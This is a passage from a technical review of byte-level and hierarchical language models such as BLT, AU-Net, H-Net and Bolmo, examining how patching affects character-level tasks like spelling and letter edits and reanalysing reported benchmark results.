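Pagnoni and colleagues ran ablations on a 1B model, changing one part at a time and training each variant on 100 billion bytes. The first varied the use of cross-attention, through which bytes and patches exchange information. Without cross-attention, the error on text like the training data was 0.866 bits per byte. With cross-attention in the last encoder layer and the first decoder layer, the error fell to 0.861. Using it in every decoder layer lowered the error to 0.846, and adding it to every encoder layer as well lowered it only slightly more, to 0.844.

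The decoder therefore benefits from repeated access to the global output. In the encoder, cross-attention helped only when the query started from a pooled summary of the patch's bytes. When every patch started from the same learned query and the decoder had no cross-attention, the error rose to at least 0.886, higher than with no cross-attention at all.

The n-gram embeddings matter too, and their effect depends on how BLT divides ten local layers between encoder and decoder:

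| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Error without n-grams | Error with n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.850 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 7 | – | 0.824 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.843 | 0.844 |

A single encoder layer works well if n-grams supply the context of each byte. Without n-grams, a deeper encoder does better, presumably because it has to work out this context itself. With five encoder layers, the n-grams no longer help. But the drop from 0.844 to 0.824 after moving only two layers to the decoder is surprisingly large, and with only one result per setting, it is hard to tell how much of it is due to chance.

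N-grams also carry information across patch boundaries. The patch "G" in the example contains one byte, but the longest n-gram ending there is "pic by G", so the patch's vector can contain some information about seven earlier characters. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) left n-grams out of their version of BLT because they wanted to control exactly how much text each patch represents.

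In experiments with 988 models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the average patch length with the lowest error for a given training budget falls as the budget grows. Pagnoni and colleagues had found that patches averaging eight bytes became more competitive as models grew, which might encourage designers to put more letters into each vector. The two results are not directly opposed, because the earlier study was partly about saving computation when the model is in use, which favours long patches. But larger models do not need longer patches just to predict text better.

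Like the MegaByte experiments, these ablations measure only how well the models predict ordinary text. They show which components BLT needs for prediction, but only suggest which ones carry information about spelling.

### Entropy drift

Entropy patching can split the same words differently when they appear again. Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate this with an MMLU question whose answer options repeat the phrase "10 times, with an rms deviation of about". Entropy patching splits the phrase into many patches the first time, but into very long ones the next three times, because the earlier occurrence is still in the entropy model's window and makes the repetition easy to predict. They call this entropy drift.

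Drift saves computation because the global model runs less often. But Pagnoni and colleagues suspected that it could harm reasoning, since the model spends the least computation on the answer options it has to compare. For their large 8B model, they therefore cleared the entropy model's context at every new line and used the rule based on rises in entropy, which reacts less to a general decline. The reset affects only where boundaries fall, and BLT itself can still attend to earlier lines.

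Spelling tasks are also repetitive. A prompt may contain a word, an edited version of it and several similar examples, so drift could split the word into several patches at first and later make it part of a longer patch. The global model would then have to recognize the same letters in vectors that group them differently. This resembles MegaByte's alignment problem, except that the split depends on the content of the preceding text instead of its length in bytes. The resets should help when the repetitions are on separate lines, but not when they are on the same line.

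After training, Pagnoni and colleagues also lowered the entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1. A lower threshold creates more boundaries, so patches are shorter and the global model runs more often. The researchers report that this improved benchmark performance but don't say by how much. A subword model has no comparable setting. BLT can handle patches shorter than those it usually saw in training because it can compute a vector for any string of bytes.

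Using the lower threshold on some benchmarks complicates comparisons between papers. The 8B model's patches averaged about 4.5 bytes on the training data but must have been shorter on those benchmarks, so its scores there don't show how well it would handle letters in patches of the original length.

### Probing the patch vectors

No published study appears to have used a probe to test BLT's patch vectors for letters, or to have altered the vectors to see how BLT's spelling changes. It is therefore unknown how much letter information the vectors retain and how much of it the global model uses.

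The closest experiment used a flat byte model. Wang and colleagues took a trained model with 28 layers and, without training it further, temporarily made some of its layers work on patches. They placed patch boundaries by entropy, as BLT does, averaged the vectors within each patch and passed the averages through the chosen layers. They then mapped the outputs back to individual bytes for any remaining layers. Performance on a range of tasks stayed close to normal when roughly the last seven layers (21 to 27) worked on patches. It suffered when the patches began much earlier, and started to recover only when they began around layer 17.

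The flat model thus tolerated averaging once many layers had processed the bytes separately. BLT condenses its bytes after a single layer, but it has the advantage of training with patches from the start. A subword model lost much of its performance when its vectors were averaged at almost any depth, so not every language model tolerates averaging. These results can't show which letters BLT's own vectors retain, because BLT computes those vectors differently.

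A direct test would have to separate the two routes. Researchers could replace the patch vectors of one word with those of another, leave the byte-level vectors unchanged, and prompt BLT to spell the word. If it still spelled the original, the letters must have bypassed the global model, and if it spelled the replacement, they must have passed through it. A probe would also have to account for the n-grams, because a letter that a classifier finds in a patch vector may come from the previous patch.

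## The Byte Latent Transformer and AU-Net on character tasks

Pagnoni and colleagues tested the 8B version of BLT on CUTE against a subword model with Llama 3's architecture and tokenizer. Both models were trained on the same text, about a trillion tokens. BLT averaged 54.1% over the 14 tasks and the subword model 27.5%. This gap is weaker evidence that patches leave letters accessible than it looks, because 60% of it comes from three tasks on which the subword model scored implausibly low. AU-Net, another hierarchical model, does not beat its own subword baseline overall.

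### Spelling a word and editing it

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two models trained on the same text.

| Task | Llama 3, letters | BLT, letters | Llama 3, words | BLT, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 1.1 | 99.9 | – | – |
| Inverse spelling | 30.1 | 99.9 | – | – |
| Containment | 0.0 | 55.9 | 55.1 | 73.5 |
| Substitution | 0.4 | 48.7 | 16.4 | 72.8 |
| Deletion | 34.6 | 35.9 | 75.5 | 56.1 |
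| Swapping | 2.6 | 11.5 | 20.1 | 21.0 |
| Insertion | 7.5 | 7.6 | 33.5 | 31.2 |
| Similarity | 43.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 90.5 |

BLT scores 99.9% both on spelling words out and on putting them back together from their letters, but averages only 25.9% on the four tasks that involve editing letters. Pagnoni and colleagues cite the two 99.9% scores as evidence of exceptional proficiency in character manipulation. But Edman and colleagues, who designed CUTE, don't count spelling as manipulation, because it only requires giving the letters in order. The BLT paper also prints some of the model's correct answers, such as "nzot" for adding "z" after every "n" in "not". These examples are unrepresentative, since BLT gets only about one insertion in thirteen right.

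The oddest result is on containment. BLT can spell nearly any common word but scores 55.9% when asked whether a word contains a given letter, where guessing would score 50%. With 1,000 questions, that is too far above 50% to be luck, but a model that could answer for only 12% of the words and guessed on the rest would get the same score. Edman and colleagues had found that subword models also spelled well but did poorly on containment.

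BLT does better on the word version of every edit, averaging 45.3%, so some of its trouble seems to be specific to letters. But it correctly swaps words, which requires no knowledge of letters, only 21% of the time. Its failures to swap letters may therefore come from not following the instruction.

BLT's lead over Llama 3 on letter edits also comes mostly from one task, substitution, where it is 48.3 points ahead. It leads by 8.9 points on swapping. Reading bytes made practically no difference on deletion and insertion, where BLT leads by 1.3 and 0.1 points.

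### Reading damaged text

Reading bytes helped more clearly with noisy text. Pagnoni and colleagues altered HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a short description continues, in five ways: dropping 10% of the characters, repeating 20% of them, mixing upper and lower case at random, capitalizing everything, or capitalizing everything and putting spaces between the letters. BLT's accuracy fell from 80.6% on the original to an average of 64.3% on the altered versions, while the Llama 3 model's fell from 79.1% to 56.9%.

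Llama 3.1, with about 16 times as much training text, also averaged 64.3%, so more data can make up for the lack of byte-level input on this test. The test only requires a model to recognise words despite their damaged spelling, which it could do from a patch vector that retains approximate information about the words but not their exact letters. On another test, converting spelling into pronunciation, BLT scored 13.0%, the Llama 3 model 11.8% and Llama 3.1 18.9%.

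### Were the subword models really that bad?

Llama 3's score of 0.0% on letter containment probably doesn't reflect how well it can tell whether a word contains a letter. To get every question wrong, the model would have to know the answers and give the opposite, or write something that the evaluation script accepts as neither yes nor no. The second explanation is far more likely. The model reached 55.1% on the word version, which has the same two possible answers, so the problem may lie in how it continued the letter-containment prompt.

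The spelling score of 1.1% may have a similar cause, since CUTE marks answers strictly. When the model is asked to replace "a" with "m" in "page", its printed answer is just a dash.

In the similarity tasks, one of the two candidates is close to the given word in spelling and the other in meaning. Llama 3 chose "period" when asked whether "timber" or "period" is closer in spelling to "time". A model that often confuses the two kinds of similarity will score below the 50% expected by chance even if its answers are in the right format, which could explain the 43.1%.

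Llama 3.1's results are even stranger. It deleted words correctly 84.5% of the time but scored 0.0% at choosing the word closer in meaning, a task on which all but one of the subword models in the original CUTE study scored between 76% and 93%. Pagnoni and colleagues report an average of 20.0% for Llama 3.1, but the 13 scores they list average 17.1%, and they list none for spelling.

Llama 3.1 8B scored much higher in another evaluation. In *EXECUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025) extended CUTE to more languages, dropped the similarity tasks and made small changes to the data. They describe the scores as largely comparable with CUTE's. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 61.9% on the 12 English tasks. Pagnoni and colleagues list its scores for 11 of these tasks, all except spelling, which average 20.2%. Its average on the same 11 tasks in *EXECUTE* would be 58.4% even if it had spelled every word correctly.

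Part of the difference may come from instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. Edman and colleagues designed CUTE for instruction-tuned models. A model without this training might encode a word's letters and still continue the prompt incorrectly.

*Bolmo* (2025) reports that another subword model, Olmo 3 7B, scores 56.9% on CUTE, slightly above BLT's 54.1%. The evaluation set-ups may differ, so a gap of a few points means little. Olmo 3 reached 72.9% after further training on a mixture in which about 0.04% of the text was CUTE-style exercises that shared no words with the test. The rest of the mixture may also have contributed to this gain.

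Pagnoni and colleagues used the original prompts and the same set-up for every model, and they concede that subword models might benefit from more prompt engineering. Treating all models alike was reasonable, but a low score could still have causes other than a lack of character knowledge. They also conclude from Llama 3.1's low scores that subword models can't easily acquire this knowledge from more data. That conclusion is poorly supported, because the same model scored 61.9% in *EXECUTE*.

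### Low scores without patches

An unfairly low baseline exaggerates BLT's lead, but it doesn't explain why BLT edits letters so badly. Patches could be the cause, but Pagnoni and colleagues did not test a byte model without patches that had the same training.

An experiment in *EXECUTE* shows how a model can fail at letter edits for other reasons. Edman and colleagues gave Llama 3.3, a subword model with 70 billion parameters, the English tasks in three forms. The first used ordinary tokens. For the second, they forced the tokenizer to split the text into bytes. For the third, they replaced each Latin letter with an Amharic character, which tokenizers mostly split into bytes anyway.

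| Letter task | Ordinary tokens | English as bytes | English in Amharic characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 99.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Inverse spelling | 99.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Containment | 75.7 | 82.8 | 98.6 |
| Substitution | 51.4 | 61.5 | 95.5 |
| Deletion | 67.5 | 78.8 | 98.9 |
| Swapping | 12.7 | 29.0 | 98.3 |
| Insertion | 13.5 | 20.9 | 98.6 |

Llama 3.3, which uses ordinary tokens, has much the same profile as BLT, with nearly perfect spelling, middling substitution, and very poor swapping and insertion. Llama 3.3 is far larger, so the two models' scores are not comparable. But the profile isn't specific to patches, since a model without them has it too.

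Splitting English into bytes improved containment and all four edits, but insertion reached only 20.9%. Little of Llama 3.3's training data contained English in this form, and its answers often had random capitals or extra spaces. It made almost no mistakes in Amharic characters, so it can carry out the edits. Edman and colleagues suspect that its training on English interferes, because models tend to write real words and grammatical sentences. A model trained on English will assign a very low probability to a correct answer such as "thebreb".

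BLT has also learned English, and the same tendency could lower its scores even if its patches hid no characters. The original CUTE study used random strings of consonants to test this, but the results would be harder to interpret for BLT. Random letters are hard to predict, so entropy patching would put many of them in patches of their own. If BLT then did better, the reason could be either the shorter patches or the absence of real words.

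Existing results from flat byte models don't rule out either explanation, because the scores depend so much on training. Wang and colleagues report that their model scored over 99% on letter insertion after fine-tuning, while Edman and Fraser's model did badly on CUTE as a whole after its mixed training.

### AU-Net: one vector for each word

AU-Net makes its patch vectors more simply than BLT does. Its name is short for autoregressive U-Net. A U-Net is an image-processing network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it, restoring details it saved along the way. *From Bytes to Ideas* (Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text. AU-Net shrinks the text from bytes to words and then expands it back to bytes.

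The AU-Net model tested on CUTE has two stages. In the first, byte-level layers process the text, and each byte can attend to earlier bytes within a window. A fixed rule then marks the end of each word, keeping together up to 16 letters, three digits or three punctuation marks. AU-Net widens the vector at each boundary from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers and passes only these vectors to the second stage, where 32 word-level layers do most of the processing.

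To return to bytes, AU-Net copies the output for each word once for every byte of the next word and applies a different matrix to each copy. For example, the output at the end of "sat" helps predict each letter of "on". AU-Net then uses skip connections to combine the copies with the byte-level vectors it saved before shrinking the text. As in BLT, information about letters can therefore reach the output without passing through the large component.

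The word-level layers receive only one vector for "strawberry", so attention has to copy the letters into it, as in SpaceByte. Videau and colleagues also tried averaging the vectors within each word, and combining them with cross-attention as BLT does. They report comparable results for all these methods on general benchmarks, which don't measure how well each method preserves spelling.

Deeper versions of AU-Net add a stage with one vector for every two words, then another with one for every four. If condensing many letters into one vector hides them, the effect should be clearest in these versions, but Videau and colleagues ran CUTE only on the two-stage model.

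### AU-Net's results

The subword baseline uses Llama 3's tokenizer and has 7.5 billion parameters, while AU-Net has 7.9 billion. Both were trained on the same web text, about 200 billion tokens, but AU-Net used roughly a quarter more computation. The table again gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Subword, letters | AU-Net, letters | Subword, words | AU-Net, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
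| Spelling | 91.5 | 97.3 | – | – |
| Inverse spelling | 80.6 | 91.7 | – | – |
| Containment | 66.7 | 59.8 | 69.9 | 61.3 |
| Deletion | 16.4 | 22.3 | 29.6 | 20.6 |
| Substitution | 7.6 | 12.3 | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| Insertion | 9.6 | 7.8 | 15.9 | 6.5 |
| Swapping | 1.6 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Similarity | 40.6 | 48.1 | 66.0 | 75.1 |

Videau and colleagues see these results as a natural trade-off between AU-Net, which handles characters explicitly and does better on letters, and the subword model, which works with word-like units and does better on words. The averages support this, with AU-Net ahead on letters, 42.7% to 39.3%, and behind on words, 31.3% to 37.4%. (These word averages are calculated from the scores in the table. The paper reports 33.1% and 36.9%, which don't match those scores.) Over all 14 tasks, the subword model is slightly ahead, 38.5% to 37.8%.

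The results on individual tasks are less consistent. The subword model is clearly better at telling whether a word contains a letter. It also leads on insertion, though by a margin small enough to be chance. AU-Net leads on swapping by three correct answers in a thousand. Its advantages on deletion and substitution are probably real, but it still fails at these tasks about 80% of the time or more. The proposed explanation is incomplete, because AU-Net's largest component also works on whole words, yet AU-Net is worse than the subword model at editing them.

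Both models do so badly at word edits that their letter scores are hard to interpret. AU-Net averages 12.9% on the four word edits and 11.1% on the letter versions. Unlike BLT, it does almost as well on letters as on words, but only because it rarely succeeds at either.

Videau and colleagues trained a flat byte transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and an AU-Net of the same size on the same data, and compared them on general benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the flat model scored 63.0%, and AU-Net scored 64.2% with about an eighth of the training computation. Testing both on CUTE would have supplied part of the missing control, but the paper's CUTE results include neither of these smaller models, so they can't show what AU-Net gains or loses by grouping bytes into words.

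### How large is BLT's advantage?

The subword baseline in the AU-Net study scored 91.5% on spelling, while the one in the BLT study scored 1.1%. They have the same tokenizer and nearly the same size, and the AU-Net study's baseline was trained on only about a fifth as much text. Videau and colleagues were surprised that it spelled so well without direct access to characters, and suggest that a model with enough capacity and data can learn to spell from patterns among tokens. Llama 3 8B also spelled well in Hiraoka and Inui's tests, so the 1.1% is the outlier and probably reflects the evaluation more than what the model knew. Some of the gap could still be real, because the two training sets differ.

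Suppose BLT's baseline had matched the AU-Net study's subword model on spelling, inverse spelling and letter containment, with its other scores unchanged. By a rough calculation, the baseline's average would rise from 27.5% to 42.3%, and BLT's lead would shrink from 26.6 points to about 12. Almost half of the remaining lead would come from tasks on whole words. On spelling alone, BLT's lead would fall from 98.8 points to 8.4, close to AU-Net's lead of 5.8.

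Letter substitution is the best remaining evidence for BLT. BLT scored 48.7%, compared with 0.4% and 7.6% for the two subword baselines and 12.3% for AU-Net. However, Llama 3.3 reached 51.4% in *EXECUTE* with ordinary tokens. BLT also had about five times as much training text as AU-Net and makes its patches differently, so comparing them can't show which of these differences helped.

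## H-Net and Bolmo: boundaries chosen by a trained predictor

The Byte Latent Transformer gets its boundaries from a separate entropy model, and AU-Net gets them from a fixed rule. H-Net and Bolmo contain a small trained boundary predictor. H-Net's predictor learns whatever boundaries help the model predict text, while Bolmo's learns to reproduce a tokenizer's boundaries, so its patches are nearly the same strings as subword tokens. Bolmo still does somewhat better on letter tasks than the subword model it came from, scoring 78.6% on CUTE against 72.9% for the subword model after further training on the same kind of text. This suggests that a model that reads bytes can use spelling information even when its patches resemble tokens.

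### How H-Net scores each byte

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, built H-Net on the idea that neighbouring bytes have similar vectors inside a word and less similar ones where something new begins. The local encoder first gives each byte a vector xₜ that reflects the text so far. A component called the router then multiplies these vectors by two learned matrices and compares each byte with the one before it:

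pₜ = ½ · (1 − cos(W_q xₜ, W_k xₜ₋₁))

The cosine is 1 if the two results point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the score pₜ lies between 0 and 1. H-Net places a boundary wherever the score is at least 0.5. The formula uses only the current byte and earlier text, so the router works the same way during generation.

The formula does not control how many boundaries there are. Left alone, the model might put one at nearly every byte, which would save no computation, or so few that the patches lose important information. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training loss, the ratio loss:

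L = N/(N − 1) · [(N − 1) · F · G + (1 − F) · (1 − G)]

N is the target patch length in bytes, F is the share of bytes with a boundary, and G is the average score. If N is 6 and every score is 0 or 1, the loss is 6 when every byte has a boundary, 1.2 when none does, and 1 when one byte in six does.

F is a count, so it doesn't change smoothly when the scores do, and training has to adjust the scores through G. The slope of the loss with respect to G is proportional to N · F − 1. It is positive when there are too many boundaries, so training lowers the scores, and negative when there are too few, so training raises them.

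This pressure is weak, because Hwang and colleagues multiply the ratio loss by only 0.03. Their smaller model with a target of six bytes settled at an average of 4.8. By the formula, missing the target by that much adds about 0.0004 to the total loss, so a tiny improvement in prediction can outweigh it.

### Training a yes-or-no decision

Training adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the error, which only works if small changes in the parameter change the error. With a threshold, they don't. Raising a score from 0.30 to 0.31, still below the threshold, adds no boundary and leaves the error the same, so the error doesn't show whether a boundary would have helped.

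H-Net uses two techniques to get around the problem. The first, smoothing, applies to the global model's outputs. H-Net blends the output ẑₜ for each patch with the blended output for the patch before it, using the boundary's score Pₜ as the weight:

z̄ₜ = Pₜ · ẑₜ + (1 − Pₜ) · z̄ₜ₋₁

A score of 1 leaves the new output unchanged. With a score of 0.5, half of the result comes from earlier patches, so a doubtful boundary has less effect. Because the blend varies smoothly with the score, training can strengthen boundaries that improve prediction and weaken the others.

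Smoothing uses only the scores of bytes that received a boundary. The second technique, a straight-through estimator, uses the scores of all bytes. H-Net assigns each byte a confidence, which is pₜ if it has a boundary and 1 − pₜ if it doesn't. When the model makes predictions, it multiplies the global output at each byte by 1, which changes nothing. During training, the adjustments are computed as if the model had multiplied by the confidence instead.

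Hwang and colleagues tested these parts by removing them. Without smoothing, the average patch length fluctuated severely during training, and prediction became much worse. Removing the straight-through estimator had a smaller effect.

### What remains of the bytes in a patch

H-Net uses the encoder's vector at the boundary byte as the patch vector and passes only that vector to the global model. If the boundary falls on the space after "enemy", the global model receives only the vector at that space. As in SpaceByte, this vector contains the spelling only if the encoder has added information about the earlier letters to it.

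SpaceByte's encoder does this with attention, while H-Net's uses four Mamba-2 layers, which are recurrent layers that read the text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. Hwang and colleagues found that these layers led to much better predictions than attention layers in the same position, which they attribute to the Mamba-2 layers' tendency to compress information. They acknowledge that recurrent layers are worse at retrieving precise details, which spelling questions depend on.

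The withheld vectors still reach the output because H-Net passes every byte's encoder vector through a linear layer and adds the result to the global output before the local decoder runs. BLT has a similar bypass, but its decoder can attend to individual earlier letters. H-Net's decoder, another four Mamba-2 layers, has access to them only through its running summary. H-Net's bypass should therefore be less suited than BLT's to copying a word letter by letter, although no experiment has tested this directly.

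### Where H-Net's boundaries fall

In English, the basic version of H-Net places most boundaries at spaces and similar characters, much as SpaceByte does by rule. A two-stage version replaces the global model with a second H-Net, which groups the first stage's patches into longer ones. The first stage puts boundaries at spaces and at the first few letters of each word, after which the rest of the word is usually easy to predict. The second stage forms units like "the backbone", "such as" and "(ii)". When Hwang and colleagues deleted the spaces from a passage, many boundaries still fell between words.

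Learning the boundaries brought little benefit in English. The larger models all used about as much computation as a subword model with 1.3 billion parameters. Among them, the one-stage H-Net had an error of 0.728 bits per byte, compared with 0.726 for an otherwise similar model with boundaries at spaces and 0.730 for the subword model. The two-stage H-Net had the lowest error, at 0.715.

In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the two-stage H-Net had a clearer lead, scoring 0.703 against 0.748 for the model with boundaries at spacelike bytes and 0.740 for the subword model. Its patches averaged 5.8 bytes, or about two Chinese characters. H-Net's boundaries still leave room for improvement, since *Scratchpad Patching* lowered the error of a model with H-Net's router by adding updates inside its patches.

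### Altered text and letter tasks

Hwang and colleagues tested their models on the same five alterations of HellaSwag as the BLT study. The models were not trained on deliberately damaged text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the larger models. Guessing would score 25%.

| Version of the text | Subword | H-Net, one stage | H-Net, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.2 |
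| All capitals | 43.0 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| Random capitals | 28.0 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| Some characters repeated | 28.5 | 31.2 | 33.0 |
| Some characters dropped | 30.7 | 32.7 | 34.7 |
| All capitals, spaces between letters | 31.6 | 30.9 | 31.1 |

More than 80% of H-Net's lead on the altered texts comes from the two versions that change only capitalization. Its lead is small when characters are missing or repeated, and it has none when spaces separate the letters. Both H-Nets do little better than guessing on the spaced version, which looks much like the spelled-out words in CUTE.

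The learned boundaries don't explain the gains either. The model with boundaries at spaces averaged 39.8% over the five alterations, slightly more than the one-stage H-Net's 38.6%.

The smaller models include a useful control, a flat byte transformer trained on the same data with about the same computation. Hwang and colleagues calculate a robustness score that corresponds to the share of above-chance accuracy a model keeps when the text is altered. The one-stage H-Net scored 37.2, the flat model 36.9 and the subword model 20.2. Patches apparently did not reduce robustness here, but the flat model answered only 40.5% of the original questions correctly, so it had little accuracy to lose.

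*Bolmo* reports that the larger H-Nets scored 17.4% (one-stage) and 24.2% (two-stage) on CUTE, both below the 27.5% of OLMo 2 1B, a subword model of similar size. Four of CUTE's 14 tasks have two possible answers, and guessing on those alone would give an overall average of about 14%, so the one-stage model could do almost none of what CUTE tests.

H-Net's results on CUTE don't clearly show whether the patches or the recurrent layers are to blame for its errors. Hwang and colleagues trained H-Net on about 100 billion tokens' worth of educational web text, which may be too little for a model to learn to follow CUTE's instructions. The two-stage version also did better than the one-stage version, although its final patches average 6.9 bytes instead of 4.7. We would expect the opposite if longer patches simply hid more letters. However, the two-stage model also has more parameters and additional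 layers that work on short patches, which may also explain its better results.

### Turning a subword model into a byte model

Bolmo starts from an already trained subword model. The 7B version uses Olmo 3 7B and keeps its transformer layers as the global model. It adds a local encoder with one recurrent layer, a boundary predictor, and a local decoder with four recurrent layers.

Bolmo also keeps the old token embeddings. It adds the embedding of the longest token that ends at each byte to that byte's own embedding. For example, the "y" in "strawberry" could receive the embedding of "berry". The encoder then processes the bytes in order, and its vector at the last byte of a patch becomes the patch vector. As in H-Net, the decoder also receives the byte-level vectors directly, through a linear layer.

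The conversion has two stages. In the first, which uses 9.8 billion tokens of text, the global model stays frozen while the new parts learn to imitate the tokenizer and the old embeddings:

- **The boundary predictor** learns to place a boundary wherever the tokenizer ends a token.
- **The local encoder** learns to produce patch vectors that have the same effect as token embeddings. The developers pass both through the first four layers of the global model and reduce the difference between the results. This worked much better than matching the embeddings directly, as Hwang and colleagues had done when they converted a Llama model.
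- **The local decoder** learns to give each token the same probability as Olmo 3 does. For "berry", the probabilities of its five bytes, including a boundary after the last one, should multiply to Olmo 3's probability for the whole token.

The decoder also receives some ordinary training in predicting the next byte. Apart from this, a perfect result would be a byte-level copy of Olmo 3, including its mistakes about letters. The whole model trains together only in the second stage, which uses 39.3 billion tokens. The global model can then learn to use information from the bytes. The boundary predictor continues to learn from the tokenizer's boundaries throughout.

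### Boundaries that depend on the next byte

Because a tokenizer's splits depend on how a word continues, a predictor that has read only the text so far can't always reproduce them. *Bolmo* illustrates the consequences with "flowerbed". A predictor without lookahead could put a boundary after every "flower", but this would also split "flowers". Or it could wait for the "b", which would produce the odd patch "flowerb". Bolmo's predictor avoids the dilemma by using the following byte. Its formula is almost the same as H-Net's, except that it compares each byte with the next one:

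pₜ = ½ · (1 − cos(W_q xₜ₊₁, W_k xₜ))

With one byte of lookahead, the predictor quickly matched more than 99% of the tokenizer's decisions. This matters because the global model was trained on tokens. In the developers' tests, predictors without lookahead could either place boundaries accurately or produce patch vectors close to the old embeddings, but not both.

Bolmo can look ahead in a prompt, where all the bytes already exist, but not in text it has yet to write. During generation, the decoder therefore predicts the boundaries itself. Its output vocabulary has 512 entries, two for each byte value, one with a boundary after the byte and one without. When Bolmo writes "flower", it can choose "r" with a boundary, which ends the patch and triggers the global model, or "r" without one, which continues the patch with the same global output. Similarly, a subword model determines where the unit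 ends when it chooses the token "flower" over "flowers".

Bolmo's boundary predictor sees the next byte, so it can't use H-Net's method of learning boundaries from prediction errors. H-Net passes its boundary scores to the decoder as precise numbers. If a score depended on the next byte, a 16-bit number could encode that byte completely, and the model might learn to read the byte from the score instead of predicting it. Bolmo's predictor passes on only the yes-or-no decision, which it learns from the tokenizer.

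### Bolmo's score and its training exercises

The developers trained Bolmo on the same CUTE-style exercises as the retrained Olmo 3. These exercises cover the test's tasks but don't use its words. The table compares CUTE averages for models trained with and without them. *Bolmo* reports all the averages except the retrained Olmo 3's 72.9%, which Edman and Fraser cite.

| Model | Input to the global model | Added exercises | CUTE |
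|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Tokens | No | 27.5 |
| BLT 1B | Patches | No | 37.6 |
| Bolmo 1B | Patches | Yes | 60.0 |
| BLT 7B | Patches | No | 52.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Tokens | No | 56.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, retrained | Tokens | Yes | 72.9 |
| Bolmo 7B | Patches | Yes | 78.6 |

Every model trained on the exercises scores higher than every model trained without them. Bolmo 1B, for example, beats BLT 7B. We can therefore learn little about patches by comparing Bolmo with BLT or with the original Olmo 3.

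The retrained Olmo 3 is a much better baseline because it received the same mixture of text as Bolmo and the same number of updates to its main layers. Bolmo 7B scores 21.7 points higher than the original Olmo 3, but retraining alone produced 16.0 of those points, which leaves 5.7 for the change from tokens to bytes. Bolmo therefore makes about a fifth fewer errors than the retrained Olmo 3.

The exercises made up only 0.04% of the training text, but that is still about 21 million tokens over both stages. Even at 100 tokens per exercise, that would be more than 200,000 exercises. Bolmo also saw about a quarter more exercises than the retrained Olmo 3, which had no equivalent of the first stage. The difference probably matters little, since most of Bolmo's parameters were frozen during that stage. Edman and Fraser see the small share of exercises as the reason Bolmo doesn't score even higher.

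Both models trained on the same exercises, so the 5.7-point gap mainly measures how well each one learns letter tasks from practice, not what it would know about letters from ordinary text alone. The gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but it compares only one trained model of each kind, and the average includes tasks on whole words. Still, it is evidence against the simplest version of the worry that patches bring back tokenization's failures. Bolmo's patches have almost the same boundaries as Olmo 3's tokens, and its global model started with the same weights, yet access to bytes gave it an advantage.

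Bolmo also did well on the multilingual EXECUTE, scoring 71.6% against 55.1% for the original Olmo 3 and 46.3% for BLT 7B. Its 16.5-point lead over Olmo 3 suggests that the skill isn't limited to English, but this comparison has the same flaw as the one on CUTE, because the original Olmo 3 hadn't been trained on the exercises. Bytes may also be less helpful in some other scripts. For example, a Chinese character takes three bytes, so a byte-level model has to treat all three as one unit before it can insert or delete a character.

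It is unclear which part of Bolmo handles the letters. One result indicates that the global model still processes its patches much like tokens. The developers took a version of Olmo 3 trained further to follow instructions, calculated how its transformer weights differed from the original's, and added the differences to Bolmo's global model. Without further training, Bolmo's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the instruction-trained Olmo 3. Changes learned on tokens would be unlikely to transfer so well if the global model now worked very differently.

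That makes it plausible that Bolmo's advantage on letters comes mostly from its byte-level layers. These layers are recurrent, like H-Net's, so recurrence alone does not prevent a high CUTE score. But the global model could also have learned to use some spelling information while otherwise working as before. Testing Bolmo with longer patches would help distinguish these explanations, because letters that pass through the global model should become harder to use as each vector represents more of them. The developers trained 1B versions with longer patches, formed by merging neighbouring tokens, and overall performance declined gradually. However, they plotted an average over nine benchmarks, only one of which was CUTE, so the average could hide a sharp drop on letter tasks.

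## Scratchpad Patching: predictions made from outdated patch vectors

Longer patches can make a model worse even if their vectors preserve every letter. In *Scratchpad Patching*, Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this loss to patch lag, which grows as the model moves through a patch because the latest global output doesn't cover the patch's earlier bytes. They reduce the lag by also running the global model on unfinished patches. This brings a model with 16-byte patches close to a flat byte model on general benchmarks, but they did not test it on letter-level tasks.

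### Inside an eight-byte patch

At each byte, the models in this study add two vectors and pass the sum to the local decoder, which predicts the next byte:

uₙ = xₙ + z̃ₖ₋₁, if byte n is in patch k but is not its last byte

uₙ = xₙ + z̃ₖ, if byte n is the last byte of patch k

Here xₙ is the local encoder's vector for byte n, and z̃ₖ is the global model's output for patch k. The vector xₙ is always up to date, but until the last byte of a patch, the model can use global outputs only up to the previous patch, because the current patch's output would reveal later bytes.

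Suppose the word "patching" forms one patch:

| Last byte read | Byte to predict | Letters the global output doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| p | a | p |
| a | t | pa |
| t | c | pat |
| c | h | patc |
| h | i | patch |
| i | n | patchi |
| n | g | patchin |
| g | first byte of the next patch | none |

The patch lag grows from one byte to seven, then drops to zero. It averages 3.5 bytes here, and would average 1.5 with four-byte patches and 7.5 with 16-byte patches. The growing lag fits the finding that MegaByte's predictions get worse towards the end of each patch.

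The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) follows the same rule. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) describes a model that, like MegaByte, shifts its patch sequence by one position.

### The recent letters are still available

When the model predicts the "g" in "patching", its global output contains no information about "patchin", but the local decoder can still attend to a separate vector for each of those seven letters, as in BLT. Both local components here can attend to all earlier bytes in the 8,192-byte context, whereas BLT's window is 512 bytes.

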